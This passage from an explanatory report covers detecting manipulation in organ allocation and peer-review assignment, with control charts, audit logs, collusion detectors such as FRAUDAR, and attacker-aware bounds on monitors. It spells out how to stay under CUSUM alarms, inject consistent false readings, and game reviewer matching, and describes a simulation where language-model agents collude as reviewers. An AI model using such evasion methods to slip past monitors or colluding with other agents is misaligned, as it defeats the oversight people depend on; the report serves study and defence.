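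HRSA now monitors organ allocation in a similar way. In August 2025 it launched a public dashboard of skipped allocations, which shows patterns by organisation and over time, according to *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. By the end of that year it had also developed internal compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations, according to *A Year in Review* (2026). These reports remain private, because a report on an organisation that places one liver in a month could reveal who received it.

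HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows the template with an invented organisation. One table compares each hospital's share of the skipped organs with its share of all organs. One hospital receives 1.4% of all the organs and 4.5% of the 156 skipped ones, which is seven skipped organs where about two would be expected. This could be favouritism, but chance would produce a gap this large for roughly one such hospital in 140, and an organisation may deal with dozens of hospitals. A hospital that often accepts difficult kidneys would also show a gap like this without being favoured.

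A bigger weakness of comparing participants with one another is that it finds outliers but misses a practice that everyone takes up. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* measured how unevenly skipping was spread among procurement organisations, using the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfectly even and values near 1 mean that a few organisations do nearly all of it. Between 2020 and 2023, the rate of skipping rose almost sevenfold while the coefficient fell from 0.89 to 0.47, so organisations looked less unusual as the problem grew.

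### Measuring one participant's effect on everyone else

Manipulation of a scarce resource usually has victims, and an output monitor can look for them by running the allocation twice, once with a participant and once without. One way to measure the influence of participant i is

Iᵢ = Σ |aⱼ − aⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾|, summed over every other participant j,

where aⱼ is what j receives and aⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is what j would have received if i had not taken part.

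Economists have long used this comparison to set prices. In 2011 Enrico Gerding, Valentin Robu and colleagues applied it to charging electric vehicles in neighbourhoods whose cables could not supply every car at once. Owners reported when their cars would be available and how much they valued each unit of electricity. The software based each owner's price on what the other owners lost as a result, and sometimes left power unused so that nobody could gain by lying. The method removes the motive for manipulation rather than detecting it, but a monitor can reuse the calculation.

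Suppose a car park can supply 30 kilowatts to four cars that each want 10, and it serves the earliest departures first. A driver who plans to leave at six reports leaving at noon and takes another driver's place. The driver's influence is 10 kilowatts, but it would also be 10 if the driver really were leaving at noon. Cash programmes with fixed budgets have the same problem, since removing any one recipient lets in one other person, whether or not the recipient cheated.

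The method is more useful for checking groups of applications and edits to records. A programme could remove all of one broker's applications and see whether the people who regain a place come mostly from one district. A hospital could reverse all of one doctor's recent changes to patient records and see who would then have received an organ offer. The second check might have raised an alarm in a case like the one alleged in Houston. It would also flag a doctor who had correctly recorded that several patients were too ill for surgery, so someone would have to read the medical notes.

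### Control charts

A control chart follows one number over time and raises an alarm when the number moves too far from its usual level. The simplest kind checks each period separately, typically against a limit three standard deviations from the mean. It catches sudden jumps but often misses small, lasting changes.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. It starts at zero and follows the recursion

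Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

where zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which month t exceeds the usual level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Analysts often set k to half the size of the change they want to detect. An attacker who knows k can keep the monthly excess below it.

Take an invented procurement organisation that places 100 kidneys a month and normally skips patients for 10% of them. Chance gives the monthly rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The organisation then starts skipping more often, with these results when k is 0.5:

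| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skipped | 14% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Sₜ | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

With h at 4, the alarm comes in month 7. A three-standard-deviation chart would never have raised an alarm, because no month came near its 19% limit.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The next table uses a standard approximation that assumes bell-shaped variation and independent months. The delay is the time taken to detect a lasting rise from 10% to 13%.

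| Limit h | Average time between false alarms, one organisation | Across 55 organisations | Average delay in detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 119 months | 2 months | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 338 months | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 938 months | 17 months | 10.3 months |

With a limit of 5, a single organisation would have a false alarm every 78 years, so 55 organisations together would have one about every year and a half. With a limit of 3, they would have five or six a year, but the monitor would catch the rise about four months sooner, which in this example means about 12 fewer kidneys placed out of order. A limit of 3 is probably the better choice if a false alarm takes an analyst a week of work, but 5 may be better if it leads to a public accusation.

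HRSA's template uses a different chart, an exponentially weighted moving average. Each month's value is 20% the new rate and 80% the previous average:

Eₜ = 0.2xₜ + 0.8Eₜ₋₁.

This cuts random variation to about a third, but a sudden, lasting change then appears only gradually. The line shows a fifth of the change after one month and about three quarters after six. The template sets no alarm limit, so someone has to look at the chart and decide when to raise an alarm.

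It also plots each organisation against the national median for the same month, but that median rises if every organisation skips more. A fixed baseline avoids this. Yu and colleagues' totals work out at about 27 skipped kidneys a month in 2020 and 66 a month in 2021. If counts varied only by chance, a national CUSUM with its baseline fixed at the 2020 level would have raised an alarm in the first month that the count reached the 2021 average, even with the alarm threshold h set at 5. The obstacle was that the network that runs the allocation system had no agreed way to count skipped patients until June 2025.

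### The fall, and whether skipping saves organs

Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reported that the dashboard showed skipping in 15.2% of allocations for all organs in June 2025, compared with the Times's figure of 19% of transplants for 2024. As described earlier, He and colleagues found that the rate for kidneys fell from 20.2% to 16.8%. One of the three researchers, Reed, sits on the network's board. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation argued that skipping had "largely resolved itself" in lung allocation. The dashboard can't have caused a decline that began before its launch, though federal pressure on the network had started earlier.

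Whether the fall is good news depends on why organisations skip people. The organisations say that following the list wastes kidneys. A kidney deteriorates on ice while hospitals consider it in turn, and a hospital may refuse a kidney after eight hours that it would have taken after two. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, accept that some kidneys need a faster route. They point out that signs a kidney may go unused appear early, often when a hospital turns it down for several of its patients at once. Overall, 28% of kidneys went unused. Among kidneys refused this way before surgeons had removed them, 35% went unused after one refusal and 88% after five.

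Guan and colleagues tested whether the kidneys that organisations place out of order are the ones likely to go unused. They trained a model to predict which donors' kidneys would go unused, using information available before any offers, and tried it on donors from the second half of 2023. The average predicted risk was 28% for donors whose kidneys were all placed in order, 40% for donors with at least one placed out of order, and 70% for donors whose kidneys went unused. On average, then, organisations skipped people for kidneys that were harder to place, but they did not target those kidneys very accurately. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that 41% of the kidneys placed out of order were in the better half by the official quality score.

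Yu and colleagues made a sharper comparison, using 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. Since the list had worked for the first kidney, poor donor quality can't easily explain why an organisation abandoned it for the second. In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the first, the obvious place to send them quickly. The kidneys placed out of order also spent longer on ice, typically 24.1 hours compared with 19.4. Among recipients who had needed dialysis, those who received these kidneys had typically spent 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for those who received the kidneys placed in order. Recipients of the out-of-order kidneys were also more likely to have private insurance. They did not live measurably longer after the transplant.

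Two kidneys from one donor can differ. About 58% of those placed out of order were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are harder to transplant. One kidney may also be damaged, which the national data don't record. A hospital that has taken one risky kidney may not want a second. These explanations could account for many individual cases, but they fit poorly with a 17-fold increase in out-of-order placement over four years, because kidney anatomy didn't change in that time.

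National trends are weak evidence against the argument that skipping prevents waste. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a web page from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, reports that more organs went unused as skipping increased. However, a growing supply of poor-quality kidneys would raise both. Comparing organisations is more informative. Lynch cites research that found no link between how much an organisation increased its skipping from 2020 to 2023 and how its rate of unused kidneys changed.

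The later decline in skipping supports the same conclusion. In He and colleagues' data, the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0% as skipping fell. Skipping stayed at about 30% for the lowest-quality kidneys, where a rescue route matters most. It declined among better kidneys, whose use held steady or rose. Comparing the quality groups across years is imperfect, though, because the formula for the quality score changed just as the second year began, so the groups no longer contain the same kinds of kidney.

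The evidence suggests that much of the skipping saved few kidneys, but it doesn't rule out a faster route for the kidneys that are hardest to place. Joel Adler, one of Yu's co-authors, told an interviewer in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) that there is little debate that such a route is needed. By January 2026 a working group had sent HRSA and the network's board a draft protocol for hard-to-place kidneys. Ashlagi and Roth would go further and recalculate the ranking as biopsy results and refusals arrive. This would also help with monitoring, because every fast placement would then follow a written rule that somebody could rerun.

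The legality of skipping patients is currently disputed. In its June 2025 proposal for counting skipped patients, OPTN (2025) maintained that some skipping is lawful under a federal regulation that lets a hospital transplant an organ into any suitable patient if the organ would otherwise be wasted. Government lawyers reply that the exception covers hospitals, not procurement organisations. The codes in the data do not show whether a departure was lawful.

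### When the record is wrong

All these figures rely on codes that procurement organisations enter about their own conduct. The network's proposal treats any of five codes as a sign of skipping and lists a fault in each. For example, staff use "other" inconsistently, and the written explanations entered with some codes are hard to analyse.

*Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* searched the free-text notes under "other" codes for clear descriptions of skipping. It found 122 kidney transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five organisations accounted for 66% of the 2023 cases. A monitor that read only the specific codes would have missed all 430 and understated how often those five organisations allocated kidneys out of sequence. Some staff may have chosen "other" innocently,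 but the monitor would still have missed those cases.

Counting every "other" code, as the official definition does, recovers these cases but adds false alarms, because staff also use "other" for unrelated reasons. A keyword search like Yu and colleagues' is a compromise that finds "expedited" but would miss a note that a kidney "went to the first hospital willing to take it". Any search of the skipping codes will miss cases where a hospital refuses a kidney on behalf of its higher-ranked patients and then accepts it for a lower-ranked one. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* classes these choices as a separate kind of out-of-order placement. When HRSA (2025) accepted the five-code definition in June, it warned that practice was likely to shift and that the network should watch for violations outside the definition.

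A more serious problem emerged that autumn, when the procurement organisation Mid-America Transplant wrote to the network about "open offers", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient instead. The procurement organisation typically later changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". HRSA (2025) told the network in a letter on 2 December that the edited record hides the first patient's acceptance, the lack of an offer to the backup patient, and the hospital's decision to switch.

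A replay would not flag such a record, because it would show one patient refusing and another, further down the list, accepting, as the rules require. HRSA also found responses that had been changed from "no" to "yes", or from either answer to a skipping code. The final data keep only the latest response for each patient, and HRSA concluded that they "do not reliably represent allocation events".

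The letter describes the open-offer edits as a way to streamline the process, not as fraud. Still, they make the recent decline harder to interpret. Recording more skipped patients as refusals could explain the fall in He and colleagues' figures, but moving cases from the specific codes to "other" can't, because the figures count both. Edits in the other direction would make skipping look more common, so it is unknown whether the figures overstate or understate it overall.

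Some events are never recorded. Ashlagi and Roth note that the system doesn't store open offers that nobody accepts. Guan and colleagues found that, for kidneys that went unused, the data don't show whether anyone tried skipping down the list. The records therefore largely omit cases where skipping failed, which is a large part of why the argument about wasted organs has been so hard to settle.

The remedy is a record that nobody can silently edit. Each correction should add an entry with the old and new values, the time, the reason and the name of the person responsible. Much of this history apparently survives in the organ system, since HRSA found the changed responses by examining the raw data. Giving auditors and researchers that history, instead of only the final version, would be an easy first step.

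Where the people who run the database might themselves be tempted to alter it, software can link the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Each fingerprint covers the new entry eₜ and the previous fingerprint:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).

If someone later changes a "yes" to a "no" in entry 500, fingerprint 500 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An outside body that received a copy of the latest fingerprint each night would notice the mismatch. Without the outside copy, an insider with full control could recalculate the whole chain without being caught.

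An intact history also lets the monitor count how often an organisation changes "yes" to "no" after acceptance. If this happens far more often than it used to, it could trigger a CUSUM alarm, whatever codes the organisation uses. But fingerprints protect only what people enter. If a coordinator phones a favoured surgeon before entering anything, the log will be incomplete, and the monitor will need evidence from outside the database, such as phone records or accounts from hospitals that never received a call.

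## Detecting groups that collude: the evidence from reviewer assignment

People who collude can each look ordinary. Suppose two researchers agree to review each other's conference papers generously. Each asks to review a dozen papers, as honest reviewers do, and includes the other's paper among them. Neither list contains anything false or odd, so a check that examines one list at a time would pass both. The only sign of the deal is that both researchers asked to review each other's papers.

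To look for signs like this, analysts treat the data as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links. In a benefits programme, the nodes could be claimants, and a link could mean that two of them share a bank account, a phone or a broker. A *dense subgraph* is a group of nodes with unusually many links among themselves. If a link runs from one person to another, such as "A asked to review B's paper", the density of a group of k people is

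density = links present / k(k − 1).

Ten people have 90 possible links, so a group with 72 of them has a density of 0.8.

*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) explains that fraud tends to produce such groups because most fraudsters want money and their accounts act in unusually close coordination. A seller of fake reviews, for example, will probably use the same hundred accounts for every customer.

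### How FRAUDAR finds a dense group

FRAUDAR is a well-known detector of this kind. It is a fixed search procedure, not a trained model. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed it to find fake reviews and followers even when the fraudsters use camouflage, meaning extra links to honest targets that make an account look normal. It works as follows:

1. Link each account to the products it has reviewed.
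2. Give every link to a product a weight of 1 / ln(n + 5), where n is the number of accounts that reviewed the product. Links to popular products therefore count for less.
3. Add up the weights of all the links and divide by the number of nodes (accounts plus products). This is the score of the whole graph.
4. Remove the node whose remaining links have the smallest total weight, and calculate the score again.
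5. Repeat until nothing is left, then report whichever group had the highest score along the way.

Suppose three fake accounts all review the same three products, which nobody else has reviewed. As camouflage, they also review a bestseller, which has reviews from 92 honest customers who reviewed nothing else. A link to an obscure product weighs 1/ln 8, or 0.48, and a link to the bestseller weighs 1/ln 100, or 0.22. The whole graph of 99 nodes scores 0.25. FRAUDAR removes the honest customers first because they have the least weight, and the score rises to 0.711. Removing the bestseller raises it to 0.721. The next removal lowers it to 0.58, and further removals lower it more, so FRAUDAR reports the three fake accounts and their three products. If every link had counted equally, the bestseller would have stayed in the group.

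Greedy peeling, which removes nodes one at a time, is fast but can miss the best group. *Dupin* (2025), a system for running such searches on very large graphs, relies on a proof that the group it finds scores at least half as high as the best one.

More camouflage would not help the fake accounts, because the score counts only links inside the group and weights each link by the product's popularity, not by what else the account has reviewed. For the same reason, the natural camouflage of old reviews would not help an account stolen from an honest customer.

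Fraudsters are harder to detect when they coordinate less closely. If each fake account reviewed only two of the three products, the group's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.51. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports experiments in which this tactic weakened FRAUDAR. The drawback for the fraudsters is that each product gets fewer fake reviews.

### How conferences assign reviewers

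Computer science conferences are a good place to test these methods because software assigns the reviewers, who often have papers of their own under review. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 21,000 submissions in its latest round (Xing and Brian, 2026, *Looking for Bidding Teammates*), too many to match to reviewers by hand.

Reviewers first *bid*, which means marking the papers they would like to review. Software also compares the text of each paper with each reviewer's past work. One detailed test of collusion detection, by Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, combined the two with a rule based on the one NeurIPS used in 2016:

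S(r, p) = ½ × T(r, p) × 2ᵇ,

where T(r, p) is the text similarity between reviewer r and paper p, from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the reviewer bid on the paper and 0 if not. An optimiser then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. In the test, every paper got three reviewers, nobody got more than six papers, and nobody reviewed a paper with which they had a declared conflict of interest.

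A bid doubles a reviewer's score for a paper. A reviewer with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.3 without a bid and 0.6 with one. But a colluder with a similarity of 0.2 who bids scores only 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 an honest reviewer with a similarity of 0.5 scores without bidding. Colluders therefore do best when they work on similar subjects.

### Hiding rings in conference data

No public dataset labels real colluders, so Jecmen and colleagues planted artificial ones in two datasets that they assumed had none. The AAMAS dataset has real bids from a 2021 conference on AI agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. It lacks authorship and text scores, so the researchers reconstructed authorship from declared conflicts of interest and simulated the text scores. The S2ORC dataset covers 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers. Its papers, authors and text scores are real, but its bids are artificial.

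The researchers picked between 2 and 34 authors at random and added bids among them until the ring reached a chosen density. They did this 50 times for each combination of size and density, then ran six detectors that could use only bids, authorship and conflicts. They measured success by overlap, which is the number of people in both the true ring and the detector's list, divided by the number in either. If a detector lists ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

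The table gives the average overlap for four of the detectors when every possible link inside the ring was present.

| Detector | What it looks for | AAMAS, ring of 10 | AAMAS, ring of 20 | S2ORC, ring of 10 | S2ORC, ring of 20 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Densest subgraph | Most links per member | 3% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| FRAUDAR | Most weighted links per node | 3% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| TellTail | More links than random rewiring would give | 2% | 100% | 3% | 99% |
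| OQC-Specialized | More bids on the group's papers than a fixed background rate | 31% | 71% | 0% | 15% |

At least one detector easily found large, blatant rings, but none easily found rings of ten. The best result for rings of ten, 31%, came from a detector that the researchers had adapted to this task, and that detector found nothing on the other dataset. Results varied so much between runs that the 31% probably averages runs that found much of the ring with runs that found almost none of it.

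Jecmen and colleagues report that undetected rings got members assigned to as many as 30% of the ring's own papers in AAMAS and 24% in S2ORC. "Undetected" is slightly too strong for the AAMAS figure, which comes from rings of 16 whose members made 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. OQC-Specialized had an average overlap of 53% with those rings, and the spread of its results suggests that it found nearly the whole ring about half the time. A conference chair who didn't know whether a ring existed would still have trouble telling which runs had succeeded.

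The test also used randomly chosen colluders. Real colluders probably share a field, which would raise their text scores and make their bids look more natural. The test may therefore understate both how often collusion succeeds and how hard it is to find.

### Why honest specialists look like a ring

Ten researchers who study auctions will probably all bid on each other's papers, because those are the papers they understand best. Conference organizers want them to bid this way. Their bids form a dense subgraph even though the researchers made no agreement to trade bids.

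Jecmen and colleagues counted such groups in the data before planting any colluders. AAMAS contained 13 groups of six reviewers in which every member had bid on a paper by every other member, and S2ORC contained 520. Groups with slightly lower density were far more common. AAMAS had at least 300,000 groups of ten with a density of 0.8 or more, although many of these share most of their members. A detector that used only size and density could not distinguish a colluding ring of ten with that density from these groups.

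But neither dataset had an honest group of ten with every link present, and the detectors still failed to find planted rings of that kind. They failed because they have to work without the ring's size, and so must compare groups of different sizes. The densest-subgraph method, for example, picks the group with the most links per member. Each member of a complete ring of ten bids on papers by nine others, but each reviewer in a loose crowd of 200 honest reviewers might bid on papers by 20 others, so the method would pick the crowd. In the experiment, it consistently returned far too many people.

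Colluding reviewers also differ from sellers of fake reviews. Creating fake reviewer accounts is hard, so colluders often act under their own names and may have real careers in the field. But camouflage is riskier for them, because reviewers can take only a few papers, and every bid on a paper from outside the group might use up a place they wanted for a friend's paper.

### Raising the text score instead

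Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah showed in 2025 that colluders can also get a particular paper assigned without bidding, by exploiting text matching. According to Xing and Brian's summary, a reviewer can prune their public list of publications so that it resembles a partner's topic, or an author can add background sentences that match a chosen reviewer's past work. Either change can raise the similarity score enough to make the assignment likely.

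Under the rule above, raising T from 0.4 to 0.8 has the same effect as a bid. A monitor that searched the bids would find no evidence of this. It would instead need to compare publication lists over time, or look for passages that have little to do with the rest of a paper. Both checks would raise false alarms, since researchers change subjects and write wide-ranging introductions for good reasons.

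Colluders can also combine the two methods. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a bid raised the chance of getting a partner's paper from 0.3% to 31%, and manipulating the text score as well raised it to 86%.

### What stronger bids and simulated agents add

In 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, received reports that authors were agreeing to bid on each other's papers. In an August letter, AAAI (2026) put the reports under ethics review but acknowledged that reciprocal assignments can arise naturally. It also barred the software from assigning two people to each other's papers after mutual bids, which limits the damage without deciding who is guilty. Under the AAAI conference rules, coordinated bidding is punishable only when it is "non-accidental", which can't be determined from the bids.

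In response to the reports, *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with known colluders. Language-model agents played 140 reviewers, whose expertise came from real researchers' profiles, and bid on 100 artificial papers. The researchers ran the conference once with all agents honest and once with some colluding in rings of two or three. Each ring contained only reviewers with overlapping expertise, unlike the random rings in the earlier test.

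With honest bidding, 28–30% of the papers that a ring would have targeted went to at least one of its members. Collusion raised this to 72–77%. Colluding reviewers then scored those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the honest reviewers of the same papers. The assignment rule probably exaggerates the effect on assignments, because moving a bid up one level, from high to very high, added 2 to the assignment score of a reviewer-paper pair, while the text match could add at most 1.

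FRAUDAR found 15 of the 18 colluders in the smaller test, but only by flagging 97 of the 140 reviewers. Its precision was 15%, compared with 13% for picking reviewers at random. FRAUDAR also flagged 13 of the same 18 people when all the agents were honest, so it was mostly detecting shared expertise.

The strength of each bid was the extra evidence that helped. When Zhou and colleagues kept only bids marked "very high", TellTail flagged about four reviewers on average, of whom about three were colluders. Precision was much better, but about 15 colluders went unflagged. The filter also relied on knowing that the simulated colluders always used the highest bid. An attacker who adapted to it could bid "high" instead, but would get fewer of the assignments they wanted.

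### Using the reviews themselves

Another approach waits until the reviews are in and checks whether a group changed the results. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, base theirs on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) principle, the same with-and-without comparison that set prices in the electric-car charging scheme. The software removes all the reviews by a suspected group G, works out again which papers the conference would accept, and calculates

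δ = 100 × (A − A₋G) / w,

where A is the number of the group's own papers accepted with its reviews included, A₋G is the number accepted without them, and w is the total number of places. If a conference accepts 800 papers, and a group's accepted papers fall from 12 to 8 without its own reviews, δ is 0.5 percentage points. Two further measures check whether the group lowered its competitors' scores, and whether reviewers disagreed unusually strongly about the group's papers.

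To test whether a result is suspicious, the software repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size. It raises an alarm at the 1% level only if at most one random group scores as high.

The chair also has to know which groups to test. The method uses reviewers' research keywords and their institutions' web domains to sort them into clusters with similar interests, then adds and removes people one at a time to strengthen the suspicious signs. Its broadest list caught about 80% of a planted ring, but contained at least 150 people even when the ring was small. For a ring of ten, no more than about 7% of the people listed could be colluders. For large rings, over 90% of the people on a stricter list were colluders, but it caught only about a fifth of the ring. The ring had to have about 120 members for the stricter list to pass the statistical test every time.

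All the collusion in these tests was artificial. The main dataset uses papers and scores from ICLR 2021, another machine-learning conference, but the organisers keep reviewers' identities secret, so the researchers assigned the reviews at random. Random assignment weakens their finding that false alarms stayed below 1%, because it removed the innocent pattern most likely to cause them. In a real conference, honest specialists often review each other's work and may sincerely rate it highly.

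### Deals between strangers

Most detection research assumes that colluders know each other and that shared papers or employers might reveal the connection. Xing and Brian found public posts in which reviewers look for strangers to trade bids and high scores with. These partners have no declared conflict of interest and may have no past connection for a monitor to find.

Xing and Brian used game theory to ask why these deals hold together. A colluder who receives a partner's paper gains nothing by writing the promised review, because the review of their own paper depends on what the partner does. Writing it takes effort and risks punishment, so in a single round both should cheat on the deal. But authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and members of a recruitment group can name people who break promises. The deal can last if

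δᵣ ≥ (dπ + cₑ)/b + c_b/(ρb).

Here δᵣ is how much a colluder values the next round relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership survives. The benefit of one inflated review is b. Its downside is the probability of detection d times the penalty π, plus the effort cₑ. The last term contains c_b, the loss from using up a bid, and ρ, the chance that the bid leads to the assignment.

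Suppose b is 1, π is 5, cₑ is 0.4, c_b is 0.03 and ρ is 0.3. With a 2% chance of detection, the right-hand side is 0.6. Doubling that chance raises the right-hand side to 0.7, which is still too low to deter a pair whose δᵣ is 0.9. That pair would stop colluding only if the chance of detection exceeded 8%. In this model, a better detector may have no deterrent effect until the chance of detection passes a threshold.

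Xing and Brian then simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of them colluding. They tested four kinds of evidence: unusual bidding, dense subgraphs, short cycles (such as two authors bidding on each other's papers), and odd text matches. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the best F₁ score, which combines precision with the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.322. At these rates of collusion and false alarms, that score corresponds to catching roughly 37% of the colluders, with about 28% of alarms correct.

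The search for cycles achieved that best result against pairs who had added extra bids as camouflage. The extra bids made these pairs easier to detect, since the same search scored only 0.156 against pairs without them. It scored 0.032 against rings of three or more people, in which each person bid on the next person's paper. Each trick hid colluders from some checks but exposed them to others, so Xing and Brian recommend combining the signals, though they did not test a combined detector.

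The simulated harm would also be hard to see in a conference's overall results. A two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. Colluders who combined all the bidding tactics pushed out 70 papers by honest authors. The papers that gained and lost places were all close to the borderline, so the average quality of accepted papers barely changed, and an output monitor that tracked it would have raised no alarm.

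The recruitment posts are real and state an intent to collude, which no pattern of bids can prove. But Xing and Brian don't link any post to a bid or review, so we can't tell from the posts how many of the deals went through. Conferences could investigate this, since they hold the bids, the assignments and the reviewers' names.

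## The case for limiting damage: attackers who know the detector

Good results on past manipulation are weak evidence that a detector will work against people who have studied it. Security researchers therefore tend to assume that the attacker knows the method, the data and the threshold, and ask how much such an attacker could take without raising an alarm. If that amount is too large, they change the system so that an undetected attack gains less. The clearest versions of this argument come from work on electricity grids and industrial plants, where physical equations or simple statistics produce most of the predictions. The same mathematics applies to any monitor that compares what people report with predictions.

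### False readings that agree with one another

Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so they estimate it from meter readings. The simplest model is

z = Hx + e,

where x is a list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, z is a list of m meter readings, and e is measurement error. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and gives the reading that each meter should show for any state. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings should agree with one another. Software finds the state x̂ that fits them best and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, called the residual, is too large:

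‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ.

Engineers choose the threshold τ to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can get around this test. The attacker picks any false change c to the state and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

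(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. Lowering τ doesn't help, because any threshold that passes the honest readings also passes the false ones.

Suppose two meters measure flows of 50 and 30, and a third measures their total, 80. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 60, the three readings can't all be right, and the best fit misses each of them by 3.3. If the attacker also raises the total to 90, the best fit matches all three exactly. Checks on a benefit claim have the same weakness when the claimant supplies all the evidence. Understating wages on the form creates a mismatch with the payslip, but altering the payslip as well removes it.

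The attacker has to control the right meters. On a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed 10 to change one chosen unknown by a chosen amount, and 4 if any error would do. An attacker with a random set of meters would need 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. The researchers acknowledge that learning H and tampering with meters are both difficult, and they tested the attack only in simulations of a simplified, linear grid. A benefit formula can be much easier to learn than H, as in Colombia, where the government gave it to local officials.

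### How much a control chart can miss

A monitor that adds up small departures over time can at least limit the total. One example is the CUSUM chart described earlier, with its monthly allowance k and alarm limit h. An attacker who controls the reported value can report an excess of k + h in the first month, which brings the sum exactly to h. Reporting an excess of k every month after that keeps it there. Over N months, the total undetected shift is

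Nk + h.

No other pattern gains more, because the chart's sum is always at least the total excess minus Nk and can't pass h without an alarm. Mashima and Cárdenas (2012), in *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, give the same margin for electricity meters.

Both k and h are measured in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives 0.5 as a common default for k. With h at 5, an attacker could add up to 12 × 0.5 + 5, or 11, standard deviations in a year without an alarm. In the earlier invented example, one standard deviation was three kidneys a month, so the procurement organisation could place 33 extra kidneys out of order that year, on top of its usual 120.

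The next table shows how tightening the chart shortens the time between false alarms. The CUSUM false-alarm times come from tables published by SAS, a statistical software company, and are based on the same assumptions as the earlier approximation.

| Chart | Most it can miss in a year (standard deviations) | Extra kidneys | Average time between false alarms, one organisation | False alarms a year, 55 organisations |
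|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each month alone, limit of 3 | 36 | 108 | 741 months | 0.9 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 11 | 33 | 931 months | 0.7 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 10 | 30 | 335 months | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 3 | 9 | 27 | 118 months | 5.6 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 11 | 33 | 737 months | 0.9 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 4 | 7 | 21 | 77 months | 8.6 |

Switching from single months to a running sum cuts the possible loss by more than two thirds and slightly reduces false alarms. Further tightening reduces the loss again but increases false alarms. With h at 4, halving k saves nine kidneys a year but adds between six and seven false alarms.

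The best settings also depend on how long an attack might last, because the attacker gains k every month but h only once. Two of the charts in the table can miss 33 kidneys in the first year. Over five years, the one with k at 0.5 could miss 105, and the one with k at 0.25 only 69. The chart with the lower k is a little slower to catch ordinary changes. It takes 11.4 months on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, compared with 10.4 for the other.

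This limit holds only while the chart's baseline stays fixed. If a programme keeps recalculating the baseline from recent data, an attacker can gradually shift it. Mashima and Cárdenas simulated this by feeding undetected false readings back into the training data of five electricity-theft detectors, and losses grew over time for four of them. Checking for a steady decline in a customer's readings exposed most of these attacks, and a simple rule against long runs of zeros would have caught the rest. An attacker could still avoid detection by lowering the readings more slowly, but would steal less.

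*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors in a system don't fade on their own, an undetected attacker who controls all the sensors can make them grow without limit. In a benefits programme, a false record that feeds into every later assessment is an error of this kind. If errors do fade, engineers can calculate the worst-case error in advance without guessing the attacker's strategy. Part of that error comes from ordinary disturbances, and the rest grows in proportion to the alarm threshold. The results suggest that engineers must accept some false alarms to keep the worst case no higher under attack than in normal operation.

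### What the limits achieved in tests

Researchers usually compare detectors by their detection and false-alarm rates, but this doesn't work for an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because the detection rate is then zero by definition. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues instead compare detectors by the worst damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time and the average time between false alarms. They tried this on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for experiments.

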